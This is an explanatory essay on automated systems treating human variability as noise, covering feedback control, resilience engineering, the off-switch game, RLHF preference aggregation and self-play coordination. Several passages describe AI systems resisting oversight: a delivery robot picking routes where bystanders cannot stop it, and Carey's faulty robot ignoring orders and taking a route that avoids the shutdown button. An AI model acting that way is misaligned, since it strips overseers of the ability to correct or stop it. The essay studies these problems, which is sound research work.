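# When autonomous systems treat human variability and improvisation as noise

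## What the concern is and where it comes from

Many automated systems hold some quantity at a target, such as the temperature of a room, the speed of a car, or the stock on a shop's shelves. The system measures how far the quantity has strayed from the target and pushes it back. Often a person caused the change, for any of many reasons, some of them good.

A driver on a narrow road comes up behind a cyclist, looks ahead, and crosses the painted line to leave some room. The driver has broken the rule about keeping in lane, but for a good reason. Suppose the car has a lane-keeping assistant, which steers back toward the middle of the lane when the car nears a line. If the assistant measures only the distance to the line, it can't distinguish a driver making room from one falling asleep. It steers back in both cases, and in the first case that means steering toward the cyclist.

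An automated system pursues a target and corrects whatever pushes it off course. The concern is that if its model of the world does not include people's reasons for acting, it will treat a person's departure from the expected pattern as an error to filter out, resist or work around, even when the departure is what keeps people safe.

*Human variability* means differences in how people, or one person at different times, act in the same situation. *Improvisation* is a deliberate departure from a plan or rule to handle a situation it wasn't designed for. *Noise* is variation that carries no information about what to do. The driver who makes room for the cyclist is improvising. A sleepy driver's drift across the lane is noise because it has no bearing on where the car should go. Much human variability is noise. People who judge the same case twice often give two different answers, and lane-keeping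 assistants exist because drivers drift. The concern therefore does not imply that either the person or the machine is generally right.

### How a feedback controller works

Feedback control is the standard method for holding a quantity at a target. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby illustrates it in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) with a heated water bath that has to stay between 36 and 37°C. Someone sets the target, say 36.5°C, and a thermometer measures the water's temperature. The controller subtracts the measurement from the target to get the error, then applies a correction that depends on the error, turning the heater up if the water is too cold. It then repeats the process with a fresh measurement. An aircraft's basic autopilot controls speed or heading the same way, with a time constant of about half a second (Boy, 2020, *Aerospace Human System Integration Evolution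 over the Last 40 Years*).

A little algebra shows where people end up in this loop. Write r for the target, y for the measurement and e = r − y for the error. The simplest controller applies a correction u = K × e, where K, the gain, sets how hard it pushes. Leaving delays aside, the measured quantity is the correction plus everything else that acts on it. Engineers lump that everything else into one term, d, the *disturbance*: any outside influence that pushes a system off its target and that the controller tries to cancel. So y = u + d, and substituting gives

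y = (K × r + d) / (1 + K)

For the lane-keeping assistant, r = 0 when distance is measured from the middle of the lane. A push that would have moved the car 1 metre moves it 10 centimetres with K = 9 and 1 centimetre with K = 99. The formula has a single term for everything the model leaves out. A gust, a rut in the road, a sleeping driver and a driver making room for a cyclist can all give that term a value of 1, and the assistant then applies the same correction to each.

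Ashby's list of disturbances for an automatic pilot includes gusts of wind, irregular engine thrust and "movements of the passengers in the plane". Counting passengers' movements as disturbances makes sense there, because walking to the back of the cabin doesn't reflect an opinion about the aircraft's pitch. It becomes a problem when a system treats a person's action as a disturbance even though it reflects a sound opinion about what the system is controlling.

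Designers choose whether a control system treats a person as a disturbance. Ashby diagrams a regulator with two inputs, the source of disturbance (D) and whoever sets the target (C). A perfect regulator gives C complete control over the outcome and D none. So as the regulator improves, a person at C gains control over the outcome and a person at D loses it.

Good control also hides the disturbances it corrects. Ashby imagines a buyer comparing the temperature records of two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of them, because a good regulator blocks the flow of information from the disturbance to the quantity it protects. Sometimes that information matters. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied the operators of industrial process plants, warned in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automatic control can "camouflage"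 a failing system by correcting against the drift, so that no trend shows until the drift is beyond control.

A disturbance to one loop can be information to another, so it is not always noise. The swerve round the cyclist disturbs the lane-keeping loop, but it is also good evidence that something is at the side of the road. Ashby partly invites equating disturbance with noise when he notes that his "disturbance" corresponds to the "noise" of Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, and that suppressing either is the same mathematical task. But he also distinguishes variety that threatens what the regulator protects, which the regulator must block, from variety that can pass through the regulator and guide its response. He says the more of this second kind, the better. His example is a fencer without armour, who survives by watching his opponent as closely as he can.

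### Three ways a system can discount people

The word "discount" covers several different faults, and a repair for one may do nothing for another.

A system's model may have no way to represent the reasons for people's actions. A lane-keeping assistant, for example, may register a driver's swerve around a cyclist only as a change of position. Adjusting the gain, which sets how strongly the system corrects the steering, will not enable it to detect the cyclist. The designer has to add something, such as a camera that detects cyclists or a rule that suspends the steering correction when the driver signals.

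A system's objective may penalize human intervention. For example, a delivery robot might be scored on parcels per hour. Its score falls when a bystander makes it stop, so a program that searches for high-scoring routes will tend to choose those where fewer people can stop it. This can happen even if the robot's model represents bystanders accurately. A better camera could make the problem worse by helping the program find routes that avoid people.

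A system's design may let people's corrections lapse. Many heating controllers accept a manual change, then return to their programmed schedule at the next switching time. Someone in a cold room may have to turn the heating up every evening, because the controller acts on each correction without updating the schedule.

None of this requires hostility, and none of it requires a machine with any awareness of itself. A water bath would do it.

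### Why a controller needs as many responses as situations

Ashby's best-known result concerns how much a regulator can achieve. He sets it up as a game in which one player, D, picks a row of a table, and the other, R, looks at the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome, and R wants an *a*.

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
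| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always win here, answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Take away column γ, though, and D wins by playing 3. In general, if no column contains the same outcome twice, a table with nine rows and three columns forces at least 9/3 = 3 different outcomes however cleverly R plays. Measured in logarithms, the variety left in the outcomes is at least the variety of the disturbances minus the variety of the responses:

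V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

This is the *law of requisite variety*. Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* adds a term for passive buffering, such as insulation around the water bath, which absorbs some disturbances without any response. Ashby points out that the law is a fact about how one can arrange entries in a table, so no future invention will overturn it.

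Every automated system has a finite set of responses, which its designers chose for the situations they anticipated. In a situation they didn't anticipate, the missing response has to come from elsewhere, usually from a person. A machine that cancels people's unusual responses therefore reduces the range of responses that the person and machine have together.

That argument is sometimes stretched into a defence of variety as such, which Ashby's mathematics does not support. His fuller version uses entropy, Shannon's measure of uncertainty. If H(D) is the entropy of the disturbances and H(R) that of the responses, then the entropy of the outcomes is at least

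H(D) + H_D(R) − H(R)

where H_D(R) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once one knows the disturbance. In other words, it is the part of the responder's variability that does not track the situation, and it comes with a plus sign: it cancels out of the responder's useful variety. A driver who swerves when there is a cyclist adds to what the car can cope with. A driver who swerves at random adds nothing. Human variability helps to the extent that it depends on what is going on, and that is something one can check.

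### What plans leave out

Ashby's law implies that plans with limited repertoires will have gaps. Three writers from quite different fields looked at who fills them.

Bainbridge, writing about factories and flight decks, observed that designers may see the operator as unreliable and inefficient and try to remove that person from the system. But designers also make mistakes, and they leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are rare and difficult, and automation has meanwhile weakened the operator's ability to do them, because physical skill decays without use. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Manual operators used to arrive fifteen to thirty minutes before a shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who takes over in an emergency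 has no time to do this. Written procedures cannot cover every possibility, so the operator has to notice where they fall short and fill in. Bainbridge found it ironic that employers train people to follow instructions and then put them in the system to supply intelligence. If she is right, automation that filters out improvisation removes the main contribution the operator is still there to make.

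In *Plans and Situated Actions*, Lucy Suchman (1985), an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, challenged the idea of a plan itself. She opens by comparing two kinds of navigator. The European charts a course in advance and works to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the western Pacific, sets off toward an island and responds to wind, waves, stars and the sound of water on the hull. He can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe his course. She argues that all purposeful action is basically like the Trukese navigator's, however much planning precedes it. People use a plan the way a traveller uses a map. The map can leave out most of the detail because, as Suchman puts it, the traveller also has the terrain to look at, whereas a machine built around a plan has only the plan.

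She tested this on a large photocopier with a computerised help system, recording pairs of new users and sorting their actions into those the machine could detect and those it could not. In one session the users wanted four copies of a document several pages long. The machine's procedure required all the pages to be in the feeder at once, but they put in only page one, pressed start, and got four copies of it. "So it made four of the first?" one of them asked. Anyone who knew the copier would have realised from this remark that something was wrong, but the sensors had correctly registered paper in the feeder and a press of the button. One of the users then replaced page one with page two, while the machine's procedure required an empty feeder, so the users and the machine were left waiting for each other.

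These users were mistaken, but the session still matters because the machine's readings would have been the same if they had been right. A system that can't detect the reasons for people's actions misses the chance to learn from a good departure or catch a bad one.

The third writer, the political scientist James C. Scott, wrote about states in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). He used the Greek word *metis* for the practical skill people acquire in responding to a changing environment, a definition that the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes. He argued that a planned social order "always ignores essential features of any real, functioning social order" (quoted in Eliason's reading notes). His clearest evidence is the work-to-rule strike. In a passage reproduced in Econlib's *KevinDC on Jakarta, Local Knowledge, Rules, and Marines*, he describes how Paris taxi drivers with a grievance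 would all start obeying every regulation in the traffic code at once, which brought the city's traffic to a halt. Such a strike is close to an experiment, because it removes the improvisation and shows what the rules achieve by themselves.

Scott opposed planning that shuts out local knowledge, not planning itself. *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) sets out his argument that the disasters he studied required a schematic plan, an ideology of total redesign, an authoritarian state to impose it and a civil society too weak to resist. His evidence is biased because he chose cases that failed. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *The Aestheticising Vice by Paul Seabright*, observes that abandoning modern standardised methods along with their excesses would also mean giving up today's higher crop yields.

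### Two ideas of safety

Resilience engineering, a branch of safety research that took shape in the 2000s, turned these observations into a programme. David Woods, one of its founders, distinguishes robustness, the ability to handle challenges that designers anticipated, from resilience, the ability to keep working when something unanticipated happens. Erik Hollnagel, another founder, proposed a new definition of safety.

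*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), written for hospitals, contrasts two views of safety. Safety-I defines safety as a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. It assumes that the parts of a system, including people, either work or fail, and that accidents have causes that investigators can find and fix. It treats people chiefly as a hazard, because they are the most variable part. Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. It treats people as a resource, because they keep adjusting their work to circumstances that no rule-writer foresaw.

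The contrast rests on a distinction between *work as imagined*, the job as designers and rule-writers describe it, and *work as done*, the job as people carry it out. Boy makes the same distinction in aviation, between the prescribed task and the activity operators perform. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of a clinical guideline for headache or asthma that is fifty pages or longer. An emergency doctor who read all of it for every such patient would have almost no time left for care. They also mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and think that obeying all of them all the time would shut the system down, much like the Paris taxis.

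They also argue that when a procedure fails once in 10,000 times, safety management studies the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes. That is a fair criticism of where attention goes, but it does not show that people's adjustments produced the successes. Some presumably came from following the procedure, and separating the two causes would require comparing people who adjusted with people who did not.

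*The ironies of human factors* (2025) applies Bainbridge's argument to the profession that studies human operators. That profession relies on training, procedures, design and automation to control human variability, yet few of those remedies would work if people couldn't vary what they do.

### The case for procedures and automation

The opposing tradition has a strong record. In the 1950s a transoceanic airliner carried a technical crew of five. According to Boy, new equipment replaced the radio operator, the navigator and the flight engineer in turn, leaving two pilots. Flying did not become more dangerous over the long run. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* reports that 2012 was the industry's safest year on record, even as traffic kept growing. This record does not show how much machines, rules and crews each contributed, but it is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that taking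 people out of the loop is reckless in itself.

Bainbridge saw ironies in automation but thought it necessary in some places. When a failure develops within seconds and without warning, as it can in a pressurised water reactor, no operator can respond in time. The reactor then needs a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought the reactor should not be built. Where designers can specify a decision completely, a computer can make it faster than a person and weigh more factors. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, propose a similar division of labour for power grids and other infrastructure. They would leave millisecond load balancing entirely to machines. In crises, they argue, events go beyond what AI systems learned from past data, and people are better at improvising. But they add that the stress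 and information overload of a crisis also degrade human judgement.

Hollnagel and colleagues concede much of this. They expect the need for adjustment to be small in well-engineered systems such as aviation and manufacturing, and they want to combine the two ideas of safety rather than replace one with the other.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, co-edited a founding volume of resilience engineering with Hollnagel and Woods in 2006, but by 2020 she had become the movement's most prominent opponent. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) argues that Safety-I is a straw man with little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least seventy years. She says they have long designed whole systems rather than just looked for broken parts. *Safety III* (2026), a later paper with the same title, describes Safety-II as the opposite of the systems engineering approach. It cites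 radiation therapy, where engineered safety methods already work in the kind of hospital that Hollnagel and colleagues consider too complex for such methods.

The other complaint is that resilience is hard to test. Engineers compute the risk of an accident as its probability times its consequences, but they have no agreed formula for resilience. Paglioni, Troxell and colleagues (2026) favour the idea and want to quantify it, yet their paper, *Developing a Quantitative Resiliency Approach*, lists five competing definitions and calls resilience poorly defined and difficult to measure. There is also a logical worry, because Hollnagel and colleagues hold that everyday variability is the source of both good and bad outcomes, and that claim, taken alone, fits any result. It becomes testable when someone specifies which variation ought to have helped in which situation, and then checks whether it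 did. One such test comes from traffic research, which found that differences in how people drive can damp disturbances in a line of cars.

Four questions apply whenever an automated system encounters a person who departs from the pattern. Did the variation carry information about what to do, or was it noise? Did the system cancel the variation, avoid it, accept it for a while, or use it? Whom did that harm, and whom did it help? If something went wrong, was the fix a better model of people, a different objective, or a lasting correction?

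## The off-switch game: when a machine stops listening to an unreliable person

A machine that may be about to make a mistake can go ahead or check with a person first. Checking helps only if the person's answer depends on whether the action is a good one. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) modelled this choice as a game simple enough to solve exactly. A machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep itself running, since it can't reach the goal once it is off, and they wanted to know when it would leave its off switch enabled. As Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017), the same mathematics covers any situation in which a machine can leave a decision to a human.

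### The rules of the game

The players are a robot and a person. The robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to the person. U is positive if the action would help and negative if it would do harm. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability for each value that U might have. The robot has no interests of its own, so its payoff is whatever the person gets. It moves first and has three options:

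- It can act at once, without giving the person a chance to intervene. The outcome is worth U.
- It can announce the action and wait. The person then either lets it go ahead, for U, or switches the robot off, for 0.
- It can switch itself off, for 0.

Putting the action to the person and accepting the answer is *deference*. The robot's incentive to defer is the gap between what it expects from asking and what it expects from the better of the other two options:

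Δ = E[π(U)U] − max{E[U], 0}

E[ ] means the average over the possible values of U, weighted by the robot's probabilities, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets an action worth U go ahead. So E[π(U)U] is the expected value of asking, E[U] is the expected value of acting at once, and 0 is the value of switching off. The robot gains by asking when Δ is positive.

Suppose a household robot is about to throw away a pile of papers on the kitchen table. It assigns a probability of 0.8 to the papers being rubbish, in which case clearing them is worth +10. Otherwise someone is halfway through sorting them, and clearing them is worth −20. The expected value of acting at once is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. Asking a person who never errs has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8, because that person lets the robot clear the papers only if they are rubbish. The gain from asking is therefore Δ = 8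 − 4 = 4.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that Δ is never negative when the person is rational, meaning that they allow the action exactly when U is not negative. If G is the expected gains (8 in the example) and L is the expected losses (4), acting is worth G − L and asking is worth G, so Δ = G − max{G − L, 0}, which is the smaller of G and L. Δ is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the papers are rubbish gains by asking, though only by 0.2. The same reasoning proves the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse on average.

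Corollary 1 deals with a robot that is certain of U. Such a robot has nothing to learn from the answer, so asking is never better than acting, and is as good only if the person never errs. If the robot is certain that the papers are rubbish and the person wrongly saves them one time in ten, asking is worth 9 and acting is worth 10. So the robot has an incentive to defer only if it is unsure what the person wants and has some confidence in the person's choices.

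### If the model treats the person as chance

The theorem assumes that the person's decision depends on U, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this assumption crucial. They also consider a robot that models the person as part of the environment, allowing the action with a fixed probability p whatever the value of U. In this model, a press of the switch gives the robot no information about U, and asking is worth p × E[U]. In the example that is 4p, which can't exceed the 4 that the robot gets by acting alone. In general p × E[U] lies between 0 and E[U], so asking is never strictly better than the best alternative.

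This result depends on the robot's model of the person, not on how good the person's judgement really is. Ashby's mathematics implied that a person's varied responses are useful only as far as they depend on the situation. The off-switch game shows that a machine can be wrong about that dependence, and so can have no reason to listen to a person whose judgement is good.

Most people are neither perfectly reliable nor random. Say the person in the kitchen gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the papers are rubbish or not. Asking is now worth

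0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

which beats 4 only if e is below one third. At e = 0.5 the person might as well toss a coin, and asking is worth 2.

Now suppose the true e is 0.1, so asking is worth 6.8. The robot has watched this person make 100 earlier decisions and disagreed with 40 of them. Ten were slips. In the other 30, the person was improvising around something the robot's model could not represent, such as a tax return due that week. The robot counts all 40 as errors, estimates e at 0.4, calculates that asking is worth 3.2, and clears the table. It gets 4 on average, which is 2.8 less than it would have got by asking. It also stops collecting the answers that might have corrected its estimate.

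Too much trust also lowers the robot's payoff. If the person errs 40% of the time but the robot assumes 10%, it asks and gets 3.2, when it could have had 4 by acting without asking. That loss of 0.8 is smaller than the 2.8 lost through too little trust, but the comparison depends on the expected payoffs. If the papers were rubbish 98 times out of 100, asking even a perfect person would add only 0.4, while relying on someone who errs 40% of the time would lose about 3.7.

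A single error rate can also mislead. Wängberg and colleagues let the person's reliability differ between good and bad actions, and show that the robot's best choice depends on both figures. An overcautious person, for example, may still be a useful safeguard. Someone who always saves the papers when they matter, but also saves them in 45% of the cases where they are rubbish, is wrong 36% of the time overall. That is above the one-third limit, but asking is worth 8 × 0.55 = 4.4, so the robot should still ask.

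### The noisily rational person

A fixed error rate is crude, because people usually take more care over important choices. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a standard model, the *noisily rational* person, who usually picks the better option and errs more often when little is at stake:

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

The number β measures how unreliable the person is. Near 0 the person never errs, and when β is very large the person allows or stops actions at random. For the papers on the table the formula gives these figures:

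| β | Stops the robot clearing rubbish | Lets the robot clear papers in use | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2% | 7.0 |
| 10 | 27% | 12% | 5.4 |
| 20 | 38% | 27% | 3.9 |
| very large | 50% | 50% | 2.0 |

The robot gets 4 by acting alone, so it asks a person whose β is 5 or 10 but not one whose β is 20.

In this model, a person chooses the worse option only by chance. Suppose a robot is learning β by watching a person, and the person stops an action that the robot is sure is worth +10. Someone with β = 20 would do that 38% of the time and someone with β = 5 only 12% of the time, so the robot should multiply its odds that the person is the less reliable type by about 3. If it is sure that the action is worth +20, the factor is about 15. People often abandon a routine because something important has come up, and a robot that can't detect what has come up will lower its estimate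 of their reliability most on those occasions.

Theorem 2 separates the part of a person's behaviour that carries information from the part that doesn't. It assumes that the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². Then

Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The second term, |μ| Pr(C), is what the robot would expect to lose if overrulings happened at random. The first term is what the robot expects to gain from them. It multiplies the robot's uncertainty by π′, the slope of π, which measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. A robot that overlooks people's reasons will underestimate this slope.

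### The same formula in training chatbots

Chatbot developers use the noisily rational model on a large scale. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) they show people two responses to a prompt and ask which is better. They fit a scoring program, the reward model, so that its scores predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that someone picks response A over response B as

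P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the scores. This is the formula for π again, with the score gap in place of U and β set to 1.

If 60% of people prefer A to B, the model estimates that A is better by ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, however strongly the other 40% object. If A is worth 1 point more than B to each person in the majority and 10 points less to each person in the minority, A is worse by 3.4 points on average, but the model still favours A by 0.41. The estimate would be the same if everyone shared one slight preference for A and sometimes chose B through random error, which is what the model always assumes.

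Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input. They imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users come mostly from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Their feedback trains the chatbot to leave the subject out. This saves the majority a little reading, but a poorer student may miss information they need to afford college.

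They prove that, with unlimited data, the fitted scores rank responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response wins when people compare it with another. They also prove that if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to the value of every response, the scores rank responses by average value. In that case pooling is harmless, and it is correct to treat disagreement as noise. This approach goes wrong when the variation depends on the response, as it does with Pell Grants, which matter enormously to some readers and hardly at all to others. Another theorem shows that no method that sees only which option people chose can always recover the ranking by average value.

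Their remedy is to predict a spread of scores for each response and treat a wide spread as a sign of hidden context. They tried it on a data set in which half the raters had judged helpfulness and half had judged harmlessness, without telling the model which was which. They then tested it on jailbreaks, prompts written to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of cases. For a model that predicted a spread, the figure was 13.4% when responses were compared by the low end of the spread, but 32.1% when they were compared by the average. Using the low end made accuracy on ordinary helpfulness only slightly worse, at 66.2% compared with 68.2% for the standard model.

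*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) offers a rough estimate of how much human disagreement is noise. The study examined two collections of comparisons in which several people had judged each pair of responses. People disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in the first collection and 24% in the second. By the researchers' classification, most of the disagreement came from matters such as how long an answer should be or what a vague prompt meant. Mistakes in the responses, which some raters may have missed or minded less, played a part in 14% of the disagreements in the first collection and 24% in the second, so plain error is a substantial minority of the variation. The classification is a judgement, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they labelled the same examples.

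Reward models trained on these collections scored one response above the other by about as wide a margin when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. The public version of one collection, HelpSteer2, left out the examples with the most disagreement, and Zhang and colleagues put them back for their study.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) examines how much average satisfaction can be lost by pooling people's preferences. Its measure, *distortion*, is the best average value any training method could achieve divided by the average value a given method does achieve, in the worst case. The loss can grow as individuals become more consistent, even though consistent people make better advisers in the off-switch game. Someone who always picks the same one of two responses shows which they prefer but not how strongly, whereas someone who wavers shows that the difference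 hardly matters to them. If people are consistent enough to choose their favourite over their least favourite 99.3% of the time, and each supplies one comparison, then in the worst case no method can secure more than about 40% of the best possible average. For very consistent people, standard RLHF does at least twice as badly as the best method studied. These are worst cases and do not measure what any deployed chatbot loses.

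The time a person takes to choose may restore some of the missing information. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use a psychological model in which people decide faster when they care more. They prove that choices and response times together reveal a group's average preference, even if each anonymous member makes only one choice. On 13,793 choices between a smaller sum of money now and a larger one later, their estimates were slightly closer to the group's average preference than the standard method's, with a similarity of about 0.998 compared with 0.994, where 1 is a perfect match. The theory assumes that everyone is equally cautious, and the usual data sets for training chatbots don't record response times.

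Other researchers try to work out who is disagreeing. According to the review *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), developers can't learn what types of rater a group contains from choices between two responses, and would need rankings of three or more. Some statistical models give each rater a reliability score. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one that gives less weight to votes from inconsistent raters. This makes sense if inconsistent raters are careless, but a rater with unusual but steady tastes could also get a low score, much as the person with the tax return did. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) addresses this by separately estimating how sharply each judge distinguishes between options and how the judge's tastes differ from the group's. *Hidden Consensus*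 (2026) warns that a method can represent diverse views and still train on one acceptable answer at the expense of the others.

For some purposes, the disagreement does not affect the result. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that two experts judging the same item disagreed 50.1% of the time, yet two separate pools of judges ranked six AI models in the same order. The rankings matched in large part because the list was short. With ten models, the same change of judges would alter the ranking with probability 0.86.

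### People whom a robot shouldn't obey

Nobody in this debate thinks machines should always obey. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child an off switch. The car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving, so Δ is negative. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) write in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a car should give way to an owner who takes over because the car is going too fast in the snow, but not to a child who switches on manual mode by accident. The game gives the right answer in all these cases if the robot's estimates are right, but a robot that badly underestimated its owner's judgment would wrongly ignore the owner too.

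Even a perfectly rational person may be the wrong one to ask if the robot knows something that the person doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with a program that offers to delete files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The program knows whether it has old code, made for 1.0, or new code, made for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, with these payoffs if the code runs:

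| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the program always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The pair can raise that to 7/4 if the program runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, since the worst result from old code is −1. So a well-informed machine can have a good reason to act without asking. A person who knows everything the program knows can safely make every decision. Sharing only some of that knowledge is less dependable, and Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the person more information makes the machine ask less often.

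### When the robot thinks it has learned enough

In the off-switch game, the robot defers because it is uncertain what the person wants, and learning reduces that uncertainty. Milli and colleagues studied a robot that receives an order at every step, infers the person's preferences from the orders so far, and acts on them. If the person sometimes errs, the ideal robot of this kind does better than one that always obeys. But it obeys less as it learns, until it follows an order only when that order is the best one available. If the robot's model is correct, this is an improvement, because it disobeys only mistaken orders.

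The approach therefore requires the robot to stay appropriately unsure, but some machine learning methods don't represent uncertainty at all. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds the robot's learning to the game. A person sends the robot a set of comparisons, such as which of two risottos has the better amount of butter. The robot estimates the person's tastes from them, then decides whether to make a new recipe, ask first or keep the old one. The person has *bounded rationality*, which here means that they make random errors or can't tell similar options apart. The paper proves that when the person makes random errors, asking is never the best choice for a robot with no uncertainty. If being asked also takes the person some effort, such a robot never asks even a perfectly rational person.

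They then simulated 1,000 cases with 30 error-prone comparisons in each. A robot that kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes never asked, while robots that kept a range of possible tastes sometimes did. The simulation confirms what the proof already implied, but it doesn't show how deployed agents behave. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers should avoid learning methods that don't measure their own uncertainty.

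In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, however, a robot was most useful to the person when it was exactly as uncertain as its evidence justified. Making it more uncertain strengthened its incentive to ask but made it less useful, and its usefulness fell more steeply when it had more actions to choose from.

### When the robot's model is wrong

The most serious objection is that a robot can be uncertain only about things its model includes. Milli and colleagues tested this by removing from the robot's model some features that the simulated person cared about. The robot then obeyed less than it should have, and it could do worse than a robot that followed every order. When they added irrelevant features instead, the robot obeyed more than necessary but still ended up doing as well as possible. A designer who isn't sure what people care about should therefore include too much in the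 model rather than too little.

They also propose that the robot obey its first few orders, ten in their simulation, and check whether any preferences it can represent would explain each one. An adequate model should be able to explain nearly all of them, so if many go unexplained, the robot concludes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying. The robot in the kitchen instead took decisions it couldn't explain as evidence that the person was unreliable. In the simulation, the check recovered much of what was lost because of the missing features, and it did no harm when nothing was missing.

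*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case in which this check fails. The person always chooses the better of two actions, but the robot's model treats both as the same action. The robot therefore predicts the person's choices perfectly and passes the check, but when it takes over, it performs the worse action every time. The lane-keeping assistant likewise treats swerves and sleepy drifts as the same thing.

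Misjudging how much people err may matter less than misjudging how they err. Milli and colleagues prove that one common method of inferring preferences leads to the same actions whatever value of β the robot assumes, because a wrong β scales all the estimated preferences by the same factor and preserves their order. But this holds only if people are noisily rational. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines the three main models used to infer preferences from behaviour, including the noisily rational one, and finds that none is robust to small deviations from its assumptions. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that reliable inference may be very difficult in practice, since no model of human behaviour will be exactly right. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*,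 questions the original theorem because a robot might not value learning and, even if it does, might not be certain to learn what people actually prefer.

Carey also worked out what happens when the fault is in the robot's objective. In his example, a risky action is worth either 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe one is worth 1. Nine robots in ten have the correct objective. The tenth has a sign error in its code and values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person orders. One game in twenty therefore ends at −50. These games lower the average by 2.5, and the other games can't make up for that because none is worth more than 2 to the person. An off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that shutting down would waste a valuable opportunity.

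Carey's alternative is a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, that works even if the rest of the program is wrong. If the robot must shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that does something else. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But it works only if the robot can't avoid the module. When Carey gave the faulty robot a route on which nobody could press the shutdown button, it took that route.

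## The Overcooked experiments: agents trained without people

Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, many programs that learn by trial and error have no explicit estimate of how reliable a person is. They learn which actions earn points with their practice partners, and if those partners are never people, they can pick up habits that people don't share.

### Practising with copies

In *self-play*, a program (called an agent) learns a game by playing it repeatedly with copies of itself. The method has produced agents that compete with human experts at Go and StarCraft. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) argued that this success would not carry over to cooperation. When an opponent plays worse than expected, the agent wins by more, but when a partner does, both score lower. In one of the paper's examples, an agent chooses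 a move that will earn the pair 8 points if the partner gives the best reply, but the partner gives the other reply and they get 1.

Suppose two cooks have to walk round a counter, and they collide unless both go the same way. One rule is "always go clockwise". Another is "go clockwise, but turn round if your partner is coming the other way". Self-play looks for the rule that scores highest when paired with a copy of itself. Two copies of either rule both go clockwise, so they never collide and the flexible rule's exception is never used. The two rules score the same, so training doesn't favour the flexible one. With a person who goes anticlockwise half the time, the rigid rule fails in half the games.

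More practice doesn't help much. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that once two copies have settled on a direction, neither gains by switching alone, so their games stop producing anything new.

### Waiting at the wrong pot

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument on a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it on a plate and deliver it. Each delivery earns both players 20 points.

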